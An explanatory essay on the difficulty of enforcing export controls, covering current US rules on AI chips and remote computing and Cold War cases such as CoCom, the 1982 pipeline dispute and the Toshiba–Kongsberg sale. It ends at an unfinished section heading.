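# Why export controls are hard to enforce, from the Cold War embargo to AI

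## What export controls are and what enforcing them requires

Export controls are rules that forbid people to send certain goods, software or know-how abroad, or to certain users, without a government licence. Most cover weapons and dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools, encryption software and fast computer chips. Governments adopt them to hold back a rival's armed forces, to slow the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, or to punish a state for its conduct. From 1949 to 1994 the Western allies ran a joint embargo on the Soviet bloc through an informal committee, CoCom. Its looser successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has a common control list that each member applies as it sees fit.

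In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on dual-use items, while the State Department handles weapons. Since October 2022, BIS has tried to keep the most advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. Buyers shut out by such a rule usually have money and good reasons to want the goods, and some sellers want their business. The effect of a control therefore depends heavily on whether officials can catch the people who break it.

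### What a control restricts

A control can attach to an item, a destination, a user or a use. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, sorts US rules in roughly this way. Item controls start from the Commerce Control List, on which BIS describes each sensitive product and gives it a classification number. The seller looks up the number and then the destination. For example, a dealer needs no licence to ship an advanced AI chip to an ordinary customer in Japan but needs one to ship it to China. User controls name particular organisations. Use controls cover items that would otherwise need no licence, because of what the buyer means to do with them. Almost anything needs a licence if it is going into a nuclear weapon, and since October 2022 many items have needed one if they are for making advanced chips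 in China. BIS also restricts services, so an American engineer may need a licence to help a Chinese factory make such chips even if every tool in the factory is foreign.

Some of these rules are much harder to enforce than others. An inspector can check the item by opening the crate. The destination is on the shipping papers, though these may be false. Checking the user means finding out who is behind the company that placed the order. The item will be used later, on the buyer's premises, so at the time of sale the only evidence of how it will be used may be the buyer's word.

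### What counts as an export

The legal meaning of "export" is wider than the everyday one. The definitions are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, the chapter that sets the scope of the Export Administration Regulations, the US rulebook for dual-use trade. They cover four kinds of event:

- **Shipment or transmission out of the country**, "in any manner". A container counts, and so does an email attachment. If the goods pass through other countries on the way, the law treats the sale as an export to the final destination.
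- **Re-export**, when someone sends an item from one foreign country to another. A distributor in Singapore who forwards American chips to a customer in Vietnam is re-exporting them, and US rules still apply.
- **Transfer within a country**, when the user or the use changes but the item stays in the same foreign country. A Chinese factory that hands an American machine to the firm next door has made one.
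- **Deemed export**, when someone in the United States reveals controlled technology or source code to a foreigner there. The law treats this as an export to the country where that person most recently took citizenship or permanent residence.

Deemed exports matter mostly to universities and research companies. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for its staff, gives demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as examples. The University of Pittsburgh warns its researchers that an export can occur "even if nothing ever leaves the research lab". With a few exceptions, the regulations do not cover software and technology that anyone may freely obtain.

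Of the four, only a shipment out of the United States passes through American customs, and only if the item is physical. A re-export crosses a foreign border, while a transfer within a country and a deemed export don't cross any border.

### Licences, lists and American reach over foreign goods

A licence is permission for a particular transaction. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announces how it will judge applications for each kind of case. A "presumption of denial" means that an applicant should expect a refusal, while "case-by-case review" leaves the outcome open. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China, subject to conditions. Officials then have to police the conditions as well, since a buyer can meet them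 on the day of delivery and break them a year later.

The Entity List names foreign companies, laboratories, agencies and individuals that US officials reasonably believe are acting against American security or foreign policy, or pose a significant risk of doing so. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, with the Treasury where appropriate, decides who goes on it. Each entry specifies which items need a licence, and the Bureau of Industry and Security allows almost no exceptions. If a Chinese university's entry covers all items under US rules, for example, a dealer needs a licence to sell it an ordinary desktop computer, even if the dealer could sell the same computer to another university in the same city without one.

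Two further rules determine when a product made abroad by a foreign firm needs an American licence. The *de minimis* rule is based on how much of the product's value comes from controlled US parts. If the share is 25% or less, the product generally falls outside US rules; for a few destinations under the heaviest restrictions, such as Iran, the limit is 10%. For example, if a French machine worth $1 million contains $200,000 of controlled American parts, the share is 20%, so the maker can sell it to Turkey without an American licence, but not to Iran. BIS has abolished the threshold for some products, including certain chip-making machines bound for China. A single controlled US chip in one of these machines can be enough to require a licence, though BIS excludes some cases.

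The foreign direct product rule applies instead according to how a product was made. It covers goods that are the "direct product" of specified US technology or software, and also goods from a foreign plant in which an essential piece of equipment is such a product. Testing equipment counts as essential. An AI chip made in Taiwan with no American components therefore still needs a US licence for export to China if the factory used a machine that is a direct product of the specified technology. There are about a dozen versions of this rule, each for particular goods, users or countries. The version for advanced AI chips applies to destinations worldwide, and BIS kept that scope when it revised its chip rules in November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026).

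American law therefore applies to a chip that moves from a factory in Taiwan to a warehouse in Malaysia to a data centre in China through three sales, even if no American takes part in any of them. But BIS cannot enforce the law until it finds out about those sales.

### The four steps of enforcement

The typical offence is diversion, in which someone moves a legally exported item to a forbidden user or country, often through a third country. The smuggler can keep the profit unless officials notice the diversion, trace who did it, have legal power over that person, and impose a penalty heavy enough to deter further diversion.

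**Noticing violations.** Investigations can begin when officials visit a buyer to check that the goods are where they should be, when customs officers hold cargo at a port, or when an insider reports a colleague, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. All of these depend on sampling or luck. The first sale usually looks lawful, and often is; the offence comes later, when the buyer resells to someone the original seller has never met. Smugglers also label controlled goods as ordinary ones, such as adapters, and busy customs officers have little reason to doubt the labels. BIS had 25 enforcement officials abroad to carry out checks in mid-2026, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress (Kessler, 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*).

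Private firms are often better placed than officials to notice a suspicious sale. Morrison Foerster's warning signs include a customer with no history in the business, a freight company listed as the final user, a payment from a firm receiving no goods, and a supposed data centre without the electricity or cooling to run what it has ordered. The seller, the shipper or the bank may see any of these, but each also earns money from the sale.

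**Tracing.** Once officials learn that chips have turned up where they should not be, they must work back through the chain of buyers. David Peters, who runs enforcement at BIS, told a House subcommittee that violators use "increasingly complex international networks" to disguise what they do (Peters (2026), in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*). A front company costs little to set up, and its owners can drop it once it attracts attention. The Entity List identifies companies by name, so it can miss a replacement. BIS has two partial remedies. It can list an address, so that every firm using that address needs a licence. In September 2025 it also issued a rule extending each listing to any foreign company at least half owned by listed firms. BIS soon suspended that rule, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension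 until 10 January 2027.

Investigators must also establish what each person knew. Many of the rules apply only if the seller had "knowledge" of the forbidden destination or use, and criminal cases need evidence of wilful or knowing misconduct. In a chain of five traders, each can claim to have believed what the next one said about where the goods were going or how they would be used.

**Legal power over the person.** American law can apply to a sale between two foreigners, but American agents cannot arrest either of them abroad. They depend on the host government even for inspections, and the Bureau of Industry and Security undertakes that its officials abroad will act consistently with that government's laws "to the extent possible". If the host government has no similar control, its police have no crime to investigate, and extradition treaties commonly require that the conduct be an offence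 in both countries. When CSIS compared allied laws after the US rules of January 2025, it found no ally with a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. The European Union had no counterpart to the Entity List and had to use sanctions law against particular firms. Most allies could put new items on their own control lists, so CSIS attributed the lack of alignment to willingness and enforcement capacity as well as missing powers.

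Washington can cut off supply to a foreigner who is out of its reach. A denial order bars a person from any transaction subject to the US regulations and makes it unlawful for anyone else to take part in one with them. This is a serious threat to a manufacturer that depends on American parts, but a broker with a rented office can get around the order by registering a new company.

The maximum criminal penalty is 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million per violation, according to the *Penalties* page of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The maximum civil penalty is $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Peters told Congress that these sums are too small to deter, and contrasted the fixed civil figure with about $1.2 million for arms exports. But the fixed figure matters only for shipments worth less than about $187,000, because above that value the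 doubled amount is larger. A bigger weakness may be that BIS seldom asks for the maximum. In most settlements it takes less, "and often much less", according to a lawyers' note on LexBlog. Kessler said that before 2025 too many businesses had seen export controls as a cost of doing business. Kessler was asking Congress for money and criticising the previous administration, and Peters was asking for heavier penalties, so their claims call for some caution, though simple arithmetic can test their complaint.

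### When smuggling pays

Suppose that a smuggler gains *m* if nobody catches the shipment and loses *F* if somebody does, and that the chance of being caught is *p*. Smuggling pays, on average, as long as

(1 − *p*) × *m* > *p* × *F*

which is the same as saying that *p* is smaller than *m* / (*m* + *F*). Let the gain be $20 million and the loss $100 million. The threshold is 20/120, or about 17%. If officials catch and punish more than one shipment in six, the trade loses money; below that it makes money.

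For a $50 million shipment, the maximum civil penalty would produce a loss of $100 million. If BIS settles for half, *F* falls to $50 million and the detection rate needed for deterrence rises to 29%. If the offender is a front company with $1 million left in its account, the rate needed is 95%, which no agency will reach. Raising the maximum lowers the rate needed. A bill described in *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control* (Office of Congressman Keith Self, 2025) would raise the maximum civil penalty from twice the transaction's value to four times. With *F* at $200 million, a detection rate of 9% would be enough, provided that the offender could pay.

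In this sum, *p* is the chance that officials complete all of the first three steps, which is the product of their chances at each step. If they notice half of all diversions, trace the culprit in half of the cases they notice, and have power over half of the culprits they trace, *p* is 12.5%. The smuggler in the example then makes an average profit of $5 million per shipment.

The calculation leaves out prison, which deters individuals more than any fine but does not deter anyone beyond the reach of arrest. It also treats the smuggler as indifferent to risk. Nobody can observe *p* directly, because that would require counting the shipments that went undetected. A rise in seizures may therefore reflect better policing or more smuggling.

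### The layers from which AI is built

Older controls mostly covered physical goods. AI depends on several different kinds of things: the machines that make chips, the chips themselves, the servers and data centres that hold them, computing time that customers rent over a network, software, and trained models. Detecting a forbidden transfer is a different task for each.

| Layer | What crosses a border | Who can see it cross | Main suppliers |
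|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | Very large equipment, spare parts, visiting engineers | Customs; the maker, whose staff often install and service the machine | Netherlands, Japan, United States |
| Chips | Small, valuable packages that look like other electronics | Customs, if the label is honest; the seller, as far as the first buyer | US firms design most of the leading ones; factories in Taiwan make them, with memory from South Korea |
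| Servers and data centres | Racks of equipment; the building, power and cooling stay put | Customs; the server maker; the host country's authorities | Server makers in the United States, Taiwan, China and elsewhere; data centres in many countries |
| Rented computing (remote access) | Instructions and data one way, results the other | The data-centre operator; no customs officer | Any country with enough chips |
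| Software | A download, or a key that unlocks a program | The seller, for licensed programs; nobody reliably, for published code | US firms for much chip-design software; contributors worldwide for open-source code |
| Trained models | A file of model weights, or only questions and answers | The developer, while the weights stay on its servers; nobody reliably, after publication | Mainly the United States and China |

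Chipmaking machines come closest to what export controls were built for. CSIS notes that one Dutch company, ASML, is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed for cutting-edge AI chips. A single firm therefore knows where each machine went, but the United States cannot control the machines without Dutch help or pressure on the Dutch. Chips also have few makers, but they pass through many more hands. CSIS quotes an estimate by the consulting firm Accenture that the inputs to a typical chip could cross borders 70 times or more before reaching the final customer.

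Rented computing lets a customer who is barred from buying chips use them remotely. A company in China can use chips in a data centre in a third country without anyone smuggling anything. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the November 2026 rule as a way to stop buyers getting round existing restrictions by this route. Only the data centre's operator is sure to hold records of who logged in, and it may be a foreign firm whose best customer is the barred one.

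For files, the law has had to depend less on what crosses a border and more on who can gain access. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) definitions, sending controlled software abroad with strong end-to-end encryption is not an export, so long as nobody deliberately stores it in a country under a US arms embargo. But handing over a password needs the same permission as handing over the software if the sender knows it would unlock the software without authorisation. Keys that renew a customer's right to use a program need whatever licence the program needs, so a seller of commercial software can still cut off a user later by declining to renew. Use of model weights can't be cut off this way once a copy is out, because anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. BIS put the weights of some advanced unpublished models on its control list in January 2025, announced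 that May that it would not enforce the rule, and removed the entry on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

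## The Cold War embargo and its leaks, 1949–1989

CoCom ran the embargo on the Soviet bloc for 45 years under unusually favorable conditions. Its members made most of the advanced technology that the Soviet Union wanted, and they feared the same enemy. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, by the political scientists Lind and Mastanduno (2025), trade with the Warsaw Pact never exceeded about a tenth of the members' total trade. The embargo still leaked, sometimes because spies and smugglers evaded it and sometimes because a member government had approved the sale.

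### How CoCom worked

CoCom was a "gentlemen's agreement" with no binding treaty, which suited governments that did not want to advertise at home that they were discriminating against Soviet trade. Officials from the United States, most other NATO countries and Japan met in Paris and kept three secret lists, covering nuclear items, weapons and dual-use industrial goods. According to Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, an item belonged on the industrial list if its main use was in making arms, if it contained know-how that would directly help an arms industry, or if the Soviet bloc was short of it and unlikely to make up the shortage soon.

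Every CoCom decision had to be unanimous. Each government then wrote the lists into its own law, issued its own licences and relied on its own customs officers and police. CoCom could not punish a member that failed to do so. Its permanent staff numbered about a dozen, on a budget of roughly $500,000 a year, and before 1976 they had no computer system and no military advisers. The chief safeguard was paperwork in which the importer's government certified who was receiving the goods, later confirmed that they had arrived, and promised that nobody would re-export them without permission.

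A member that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc could ask for an exception, arguing that the item no longer mattered militarily or that the buyer was unlikely to use it militarily. All the other members had to agree. As relations with Moscow eased in the 1970s, the exceptions ran into the thousands each year. The United States asked for many of them, and its allies asked for more as its own requests increased.

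Some firms sold restricted goods without asking CoCom. In 1976 the Cyril Bath Company, an American maker of machine tools, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government refused because the Soviet aircraft industry could use them. It reversed its decision when it learned that the Soviets could get such presses from France, and took the case to CoCom. French firms had already sold the Soviets similar presses without telling CoCom, but France never admitted it, so CoCom rejected the American application. Cyril Bath, which had followed the rules, lost the sale.

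The United States also kept its own controls on top of the common ones. In the late 1980s its public control list had 214 categories, of which only 124 matched CoCom's, according to Wrubel. It was the only member that claimed a right to control what happened to its goods after they reached another country. Several allies thought this infringed their sovereignty.

### Why the lists grew

In the early years the embargo lists were very broad and even included typewriters, as Galeev and Sastry mention in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*. By the 1960s the members had settled on a narrower embargo, and Lind and Mastanduno think CoCom worked reasonably well in that decade. From the late 1970s the lists grew longer again.

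One reason was that the military economy was hard to separate from the civilian one. Trucks carry soldiers as well as grain, and a factory that makes circuit boards for telephones can make them for radar. Whenever the Soviet Union looked more threatening, as it did after the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, American officials wanted to restrict whatever strengthened its industry. William Root, who ran the State Department's East–West trade office, argued in an article reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982) that if any trade at all frees resources for the military, the logical policy is a total embargo.

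The Pentagon also changed what it was trying to protect. In 1976 the Bucy Report, a study by an advisory panel, argued that knowing how to design and manufacture a product mattered more than the product itself. This made strategic sense because a country that learns to make chips no longer needs to smuggle them. But know-how is harder to list than goods, and civilian and military factories use the same know-how. The Pentagon's resulting list of critical technologies ran to about 800 pages. The Bucy Report even favoured controlling computers for commercial use, because using them would improve the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology.

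Presidents Carter and Reagan also tightened controls for foreign policy reasons, in response to the trial of a dissident, the invasion of Afghanistan and the crackdown in Poland. The allies had agreed to withhold military technology, but they objected to using the same controls to punish Soviet conduct. Domestic politics also favored tighter controls. Officials might annoy one company if they refused a harmless sale, but they could expect questions from Congress if they approved a product that later turned up in a weapon. In the 1980s the Pentagon still insisted on controls for personal computers that, as *The Economist* pointed out, anyone could buy in a thousand places.

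Long lists of controlled goods reduced the embargo's authority in the countries that had to enforce it. *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken 1988), a study for the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, found that many European engineers and businessmen came to regard CoCom's rules as a way of protecting American industry.

### Sales that governments had approved

Two of the most criticised transfers of the period broke no rules. The first was in the 1970s, when the Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant, sell the Soviet Union precision grinding machines for making small, high-quality ball bearings. A ballistic missile navigates with gyroscopes, which register where it is pointing, and accelerometers, which register changes in its speed. Poor bearings make these instruments drift, and a small error early in the flight becomes a large one at the target. Soviet missiles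 became markedly more accurate over the same decade.

In an April 1982 report, which the Congressional Research Service reprinted for Congress, the CIA presented the machines as part of the explanation, but other facts in the report make the sale look less decisive. Several other countries sold similar but slower machines, and a few from any of these suppliers would have met the missile programme's needs. The Soviets could probably also have used their own grinding machines, if they had been willing to take longer and throw away most of what they made. The sale therefore saved them time and increased their output. An American refusal would have slowed them somewhat, provided that the other suppliers refused as well.

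The second case was the Kama River truck plant, which the Soviet Union built over about seven years with more than $1.5 billion worth of American and West European equipment. Western governments had classed the equipment as non-strategic. By 1981 the plant was making large numbers of trucks to military specifications, and Soviet forces were driving them in Afghanistan. The machines were still in the factory for which the Soviets had bought them, so this was not diversion in the usual sense, and only the trucks would have shown an inspector that anything was wrong.

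The Soviets bought two huge floating drydocks from the West for civilian use, then sent one to their Pacific Fleet in 1978 and the other to their Northern Fleet in 1981. No other dock in either fleet could service the new Kiev-class aircraft carriers, and the West had no means of getting the docks back.

### The Soviet shopping list

The Soviet Union used its intelligence services to obtain what it could not buy openly. In 1963 the KGB set up Directorate T to collect Western science and technology. The fullest public description of its work is the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), which drew on internal Soviet records.

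Soviet weapons designers requested specific items, such as the technical manuals of an IBM 370 computer or a particular American machine for testing memory chips. The Military Industrial Commission, which oversaw arms production, approved the requests, set a maximum price for each and divided them among the KGB, military intelligence (the GRU), the East European services, the trade ministry and scientific bodies. In the early 1980s it issued more than 3,500 requests a year, and the collectors satisfied about a third. The KGB's Directorate T had around 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them abroad. The GRU had some 1,500 officers abroad, all expected to collect technology as part of their work.

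Export controls could not have stopped much of what the Soviets acquired. About 90% of the roughly 100,000 documents they obtained each year were unclassified, including NASA studies and papers from scientific conferences. But of the items that the Soviets themselves rated most significant, about 76% had probably been under some kind of Western control.

A separate programme bought factory equipment in bulk, mainly for making chips and computers. It relied on private traders, who set up front companies, falsified papers and arranged shipping. They often signed their contracts in Moscow and took payment by letter of credit, so Soviet officials ran almost no risk. One trader, a West German called Richard Mueller, at one time had more than 75 firms in six countries. In late 1983 he tried to send seven large American VAX computers to the Soviet Union through South Africa and West Germany, but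 Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the consignment. The Pentagon knew of more than 300 firms in over 30 countries doing similar work. Between the early 1970s and the early 1980s the Soviets acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chip-making equipment, some of it legally.

### Where the famous numbers came from

In 1982 John McMahon, deputy director of the CIA, said that Soviet intelligence had obtained about 75% of the militarily significant technology that the Soviets had acquired from the West. The figure is not the Western share of all Soviet military technology. It also includes material that intelligence officers gathered openly, so not all of the 75% was stolen. In the statement Lind and Mastanduno quote, McMahon does not explain how the CIA calculated the figure.

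Later figures suggest that the CIA had the right order of magnitude, but they depend on what is counted. According to the Pentagon's 1985 paper, the Soviet and East European services together accounted for 60 to 70% of the Military Industrial Commission requests that were met and supplied about 90% of the most significant items. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites* attributes about 70% of the most significant items to the KGB and GRU alone.

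The other well-known estimate also comes from the 1985 paper, which put the Western lead in microelectronics at 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s and four to six years a decade later. It attributed the change largely to the chip-making equipment that the Soviets had acquired. Lind and Mastanduno trace the estimate to the "Farewell" documents, which an insider in Directorate T had passed to the West. Those documents could show what the Soviets had collected, but measuring a lead also requires knowing when each side first produced comparable chips. The paper gives no such dates and no calculation.

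The Pentagon issued the paper but may not have written it. Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, wrote in a covering note to a copy he sent out, *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, that the unnamed authors' "graphics and style" might look familiar. Both agencies belonged to an administration that wanted tighter controls. Jonathan Bingham, who chaired the House subcommittee on trade policy, thought the administration was overstating the problem. The equipment count is better evidence than the estimate of years because it came from many separate cases.

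### The gas pipeline dispute of 1982

The worst quarrel within the alliance was over goods that CoCom did not restrict. At the start of the 1980s, West European companies had contracts to supply pipe, turbines and compressors for a pipeline to bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. Their governments wanted the gas and the jobs. The Reagan administration feared that the pipeline would earn Moscow hard currency and give it leverage over the countries that bought the gas.

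In November 1981 the CIA (1981) advised that even comprehensive Western sanctions would have little effect on Soviet military programmes in the near term, though sanctions lasting several years could slow improvements in the quality of weapons. A month later the Polish government declared martial law. Reagan held Moscow responsible, and on 29 December he stopped American companies from exporting equipment for the Soviet gas pipeline. The ban prevented General Electric from supplying rotors for the turbines that would pump the gas. But European firms were building the turbines, and the French company Alsthom-Atlantique had a licence from General Electric to make the rotors.

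On 18 June 1982 Reagan therefore extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms that used American technology under licence. The extended ban applied even to contracts they had already signed.

The European governments replied that American law had no force on their territory. Britain invoked a 1980 statute, written to resist this kind of claim, and forbade several companies from complying with the ban, including the turbine maker John Brown. France ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver compressors it had already finished, and at the end of August a Soviet ship left Le Havre with the first of them. Italy and West Germany also backed their firms. In September a court in The Hague ordered the Dutch subsidiary of another American company to deliver its goods despite the ban.

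The Commerce Department responded with denial orders against the offending firms. It soon narrowed the orders to oil and gas equipment, because a complete cut-off would have hurt large companies in allied countries and their American suppliers. Dresser France could obey one government only by breaking the other's law.

Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November 1982. He announced that the allies had agreed to study their trade with the Soviet bloc together and to strengthen CoCom's controls, but France denied the same day that it was party to any agreement. The pipeline was completed and carried gas. The United States had shown that it could penalize European companies for disobeying it, but it could not make them obey when their own governments had ordered them to deliver.

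### The Toshiba–Kongsberg sale

While the governments argued about gas, two companies were preparing a sale that CoCom plainly prohibited, of milling machines for cutting ships' propellers. A milling machine shapes metal with a rotating tool, and each of its "axes" is a direction in which it can move or turn the tool or the workpiece. A machine that controls only two axes at once can follow fairly simple curves, but one that controls more can closely follow the twisted surface of a propeller blade and leave it smooth. The shape and smoothness of the blades affect how easily a submarine can be detected. Where a spinning blade lowers the water pressure far enough, bubbles form and collapse with a noise that sonar operators can hear at a great distance. According to Wrubel, the Soviets had learned from the American spy John Walker how easily the US Navy was tracking their submarines by propeller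 noise.

Around the beginning of 1980 a Soviet trade organisation approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow. Wako Koeki put it in touch with Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics group Toshiba. In 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four machines for about $17 million. Each was two storeys high, weighed at least 100 tonnes and could move nine axes at once. The Soviets insisted that the controllers, the computers that guide the cutting, come from Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, an arms company owned by the Norwegian state.

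CoCom's rules allowed companies to export only controllers that ran no more than two axes at a time, so both companies lied. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was selling a two-axis model to an electricity utility in Leningrad. That model did not appear in the company's sales brochures, but nobody at the ministry questioned it. Kongsberg told the Norwegian authorities that its controllers were the permitted two-axis version. Customs officers in both countries checked the papers but, as Wicken explains, had no means of checking the equipment. Norway had six officials to handle all its export licensing. Even an officer who opened the crates would have missed the violation without knowing that a controller sold under a permitted name could run nine axes.

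Engineers from both companies then travelled to a Leningrad shipyard to install the machines and train the staff. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), a second order followed in 1983 for four five-axis machines at $10.7 million, and Toshiba Machine passed them off as drilling machines. Lawyers hired by Toshiba to investigate concluded that Toshiba Machine's most senior managers had authorised the sales, The Christian Science Monitor reported.

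Toshiba Machine had turned down earlier Soviet requests, but Lind and Mastanduno report that it reconsidered after learning that French firms were already selling the Soviets similar machines in breach of the rules. The French government later defended those sales by arguing that the machines were only slightly above the limit, that détente had been in fashion, and that CoCom did not work very well anyway. Firms in other countries had done the same. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*, Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German companies had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controllers over ten years.

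Kongsberg had illegally exported more than 100 control systems since 1974. Most could steer three axes, one more than the limit, and Wicken doubts that these did much for Soviet industry. Three later orders, for systems with five and nine axes, were more serious. The division that made the systems was close to bankruptcy and needed any order it could get.

No inspection uncovered the sale. Kumagai, who had represented Wako Koeki in Moscow, lost his job and reportedly demanded money for his silence. When he did not get it, he wrote to CoCom in December 1985. Pentagon officials said they had pieced the sale together from a series of clues. Both accounts could be true, but in either case the machines had been in Leningrad for a year or more before anyone acted.

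The Japanese government barred Toshiba Machine from trading with communist countries for a year, police arrested two employees, and the chairman and president of the parent company resigned. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and prosecuted its manager. In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years and excluded both companies and Toshiba's parent company from US government contracts for the same period, as Marks recounts in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*. Even Stephen Bryen, the Pentagon official in charge of technology security, had opposed an import ban because it would punish the firms under a law passed after the offence, he said in Multinational Monitor's *An Interview With Stephen Bryen* (1987).

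King's College London estimates that the Japanese trade ban cost Toshiba Machine more than $100 million, against sales of about $28 million. If the whole $28 million had been profit, then by the earlier formula the sale was a bad bet if the chance of being caught was above 28/128, or about 22%. But the companies had good reason to think the chance was much lower, since Kongsberg had been breaking the rules for years without trouble. They also had no reason to expect such a penalty. According to a September 1987 administration paper in the archive of the CIA (1987), Japan and Norway had lacked punishments in proportion to the offence, and both then changed their laws. Japan raised the maximum prison term from three years to five and planned to increase its licensing inspectors from 34 to 80. Norway proposed extending the period in which it could prosecute from two years to ten.

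### Did the machines make Soviet submarines quieter?

American politicians had no doubt that the sale had helped the Soviet Union make its submarines quieter. Senator Jesse Helms told the Senate that NATO could hear Soviet submarines from 200 miles away before the sale but from only 10 miles away after it. One Pentagon official estimated that the Soviets had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would have to spend $25–30 billion to restore its advantage. A White House statement from September described the machines as destined for the Soviet programme to quiet submarines (Reagan Library, 1987).

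The Japanese government disputed the damage at the time, and there are several reasons to doubt the larger claims. The first machines were not running until late 1983, but the Soviet navy's Victor III submarines, already much quieter than their predecessors, had entered service in the late 1970s. A submarine's noise also comes from its engines and pumps and from water flowing over the hull, which a better propeller does not change. Soviet scientists had published important research on propeller noise between 1969 and 1974, as Wicken notes, so they understood the problem before they bought the machines. American officials were also unsure which machines had done the harm. At first they blamed the nine-axis models, but by June 1987 they thought the Soviets had used the five-axis ones for submarines and the larger ones for aircraft carriers.

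Estimates of the cost to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, which suggests that nobody had a reliable way to calculate it. The people making the estimates also had something to gain. Wicken argues that Bryen's office publicised the case to defeat a campaign in Congress for looser controls, and that anger about the trade deficit with Japan accounted for the rest of the outcry. Most likely, the machines helped Soviet shipyards make good propellers faster and in larger numbers, continuing an improvement that had begun without them.

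### Did the embargo work?

Whether the embargo worked depends on what it was for. CoCom failed if its purpose was to prevent the Soviet Union from becoming a military equal, but if the purpose was to keep Western weapons technically ahead, the West did stay ahead in most fields. In 1988 the Pentagon rated the United States as equal or superior in 25 of 31 major types of weapon, while warning that the gap was closing, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Closing Arms Technology Gap, U.S. Says*. It is harder to determine how much of that lead was due to the embargo.

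Marks writes that export controls, together with NATO, perhaps played the key role in the Cold War. He adds that the Soviet Union made controlling exports easier by choosing to trade little with the West. Galeev and Sastry also conclude that CoCom worked, though they describe evasions of it at length. The economist Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet use of Western technology in detail, was more guarded. He judged that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development because it helped delay that development.

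Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet economy did more than the controls to hold the country back, though they do not deny that the controls mattered. The Soviets obtained much of the technology they wanted and then struggled to use it. A factory manager had a quota to meet, and stopping production to install an unfamiliar process put it at risk. Factories had few direct links with one another, so a method that worked in one did not spread to the next. In the chemical industry, which bought Western plant legally, managers made British exporters rewrite the operating instructions to specify which way to turn a valve and how many times. By the time Soviet engineers had copied a Western production line, Western firms had moved on to a better one. Galeev and Sastry add evidence from Soviet archives that state bodies bid against each other for the same equipment. A truck factory, a military plant,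 the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all sought the same IBM computer.

American officials had noticed the same weakness. The Pentagon's 1985 paper blamed poor incentives, rigid bureaucracy and secrecy for the Soviet Union's continuing dependence on the West. In the Pentagon's view, Soviet basic science was strong, but Soviet industry had trouble getting advanced devices into mass production.

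This argument is more convincing for the civilian economy than for the arms industry, which was CoCom's target. Soviet weapons makers had priority for money, equipment and talented engineers, and they absorbed a good deal of Western technology. They copied Intel's 8080A processor closely, even keeping part of its name, and used Western equipment throughout their chip factories. A US intelligence estimate in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* called Western technology a major factor in Soviet advances in microelectronics and computers. If the arms industry could use the technology it obtained, limiting how much it obtained mattered. Soviet collectors failed to meet about two-thirds of the Military Industrial Commission's requests each year, which the Pentagon took as a sign that Western controls and counter-intelligence were having some effect.

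The embargo may also have made Western technology harder to absorb. A legal customer gets training, spare parts and the next model, while a smuggler usually provides nothing after delivering the machine. The Soviet chip industry had to piece together its production lines from hundreds of separate purchases, and some of its trouble in using the equipment may have come from how it was acquired. But the chemical plants had all the help a legal customer could want, and they also stayed dependent on foreign suppliers. Their experience supports Lind and Mastanduno, at least outside the arms industry. Nobody can know how a Soviet arms industry with free access to Western chip-making equipment would have fared, and the evidence supports little more than Hanson's "probably".

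## The argument for coordinated rather than unilateral controls

The pipeline dispute showed that the United States could not impose a control on allies who rejected it. In the following years, a more general argument took shape in Washington that a control works only if the main supplier countries adopt it together and enforce it with equal care. The best-known version came in 1987 from a panel of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, engineering and medicine. The panel's chairman, Lew Allen, was a retired Air Force general who had run the National Security Agency. The panel supported the embargo on the Soviet bloc but objected that the United States controlled too many goods, and controlled too many of them alone.

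### What a lone supplier gives up

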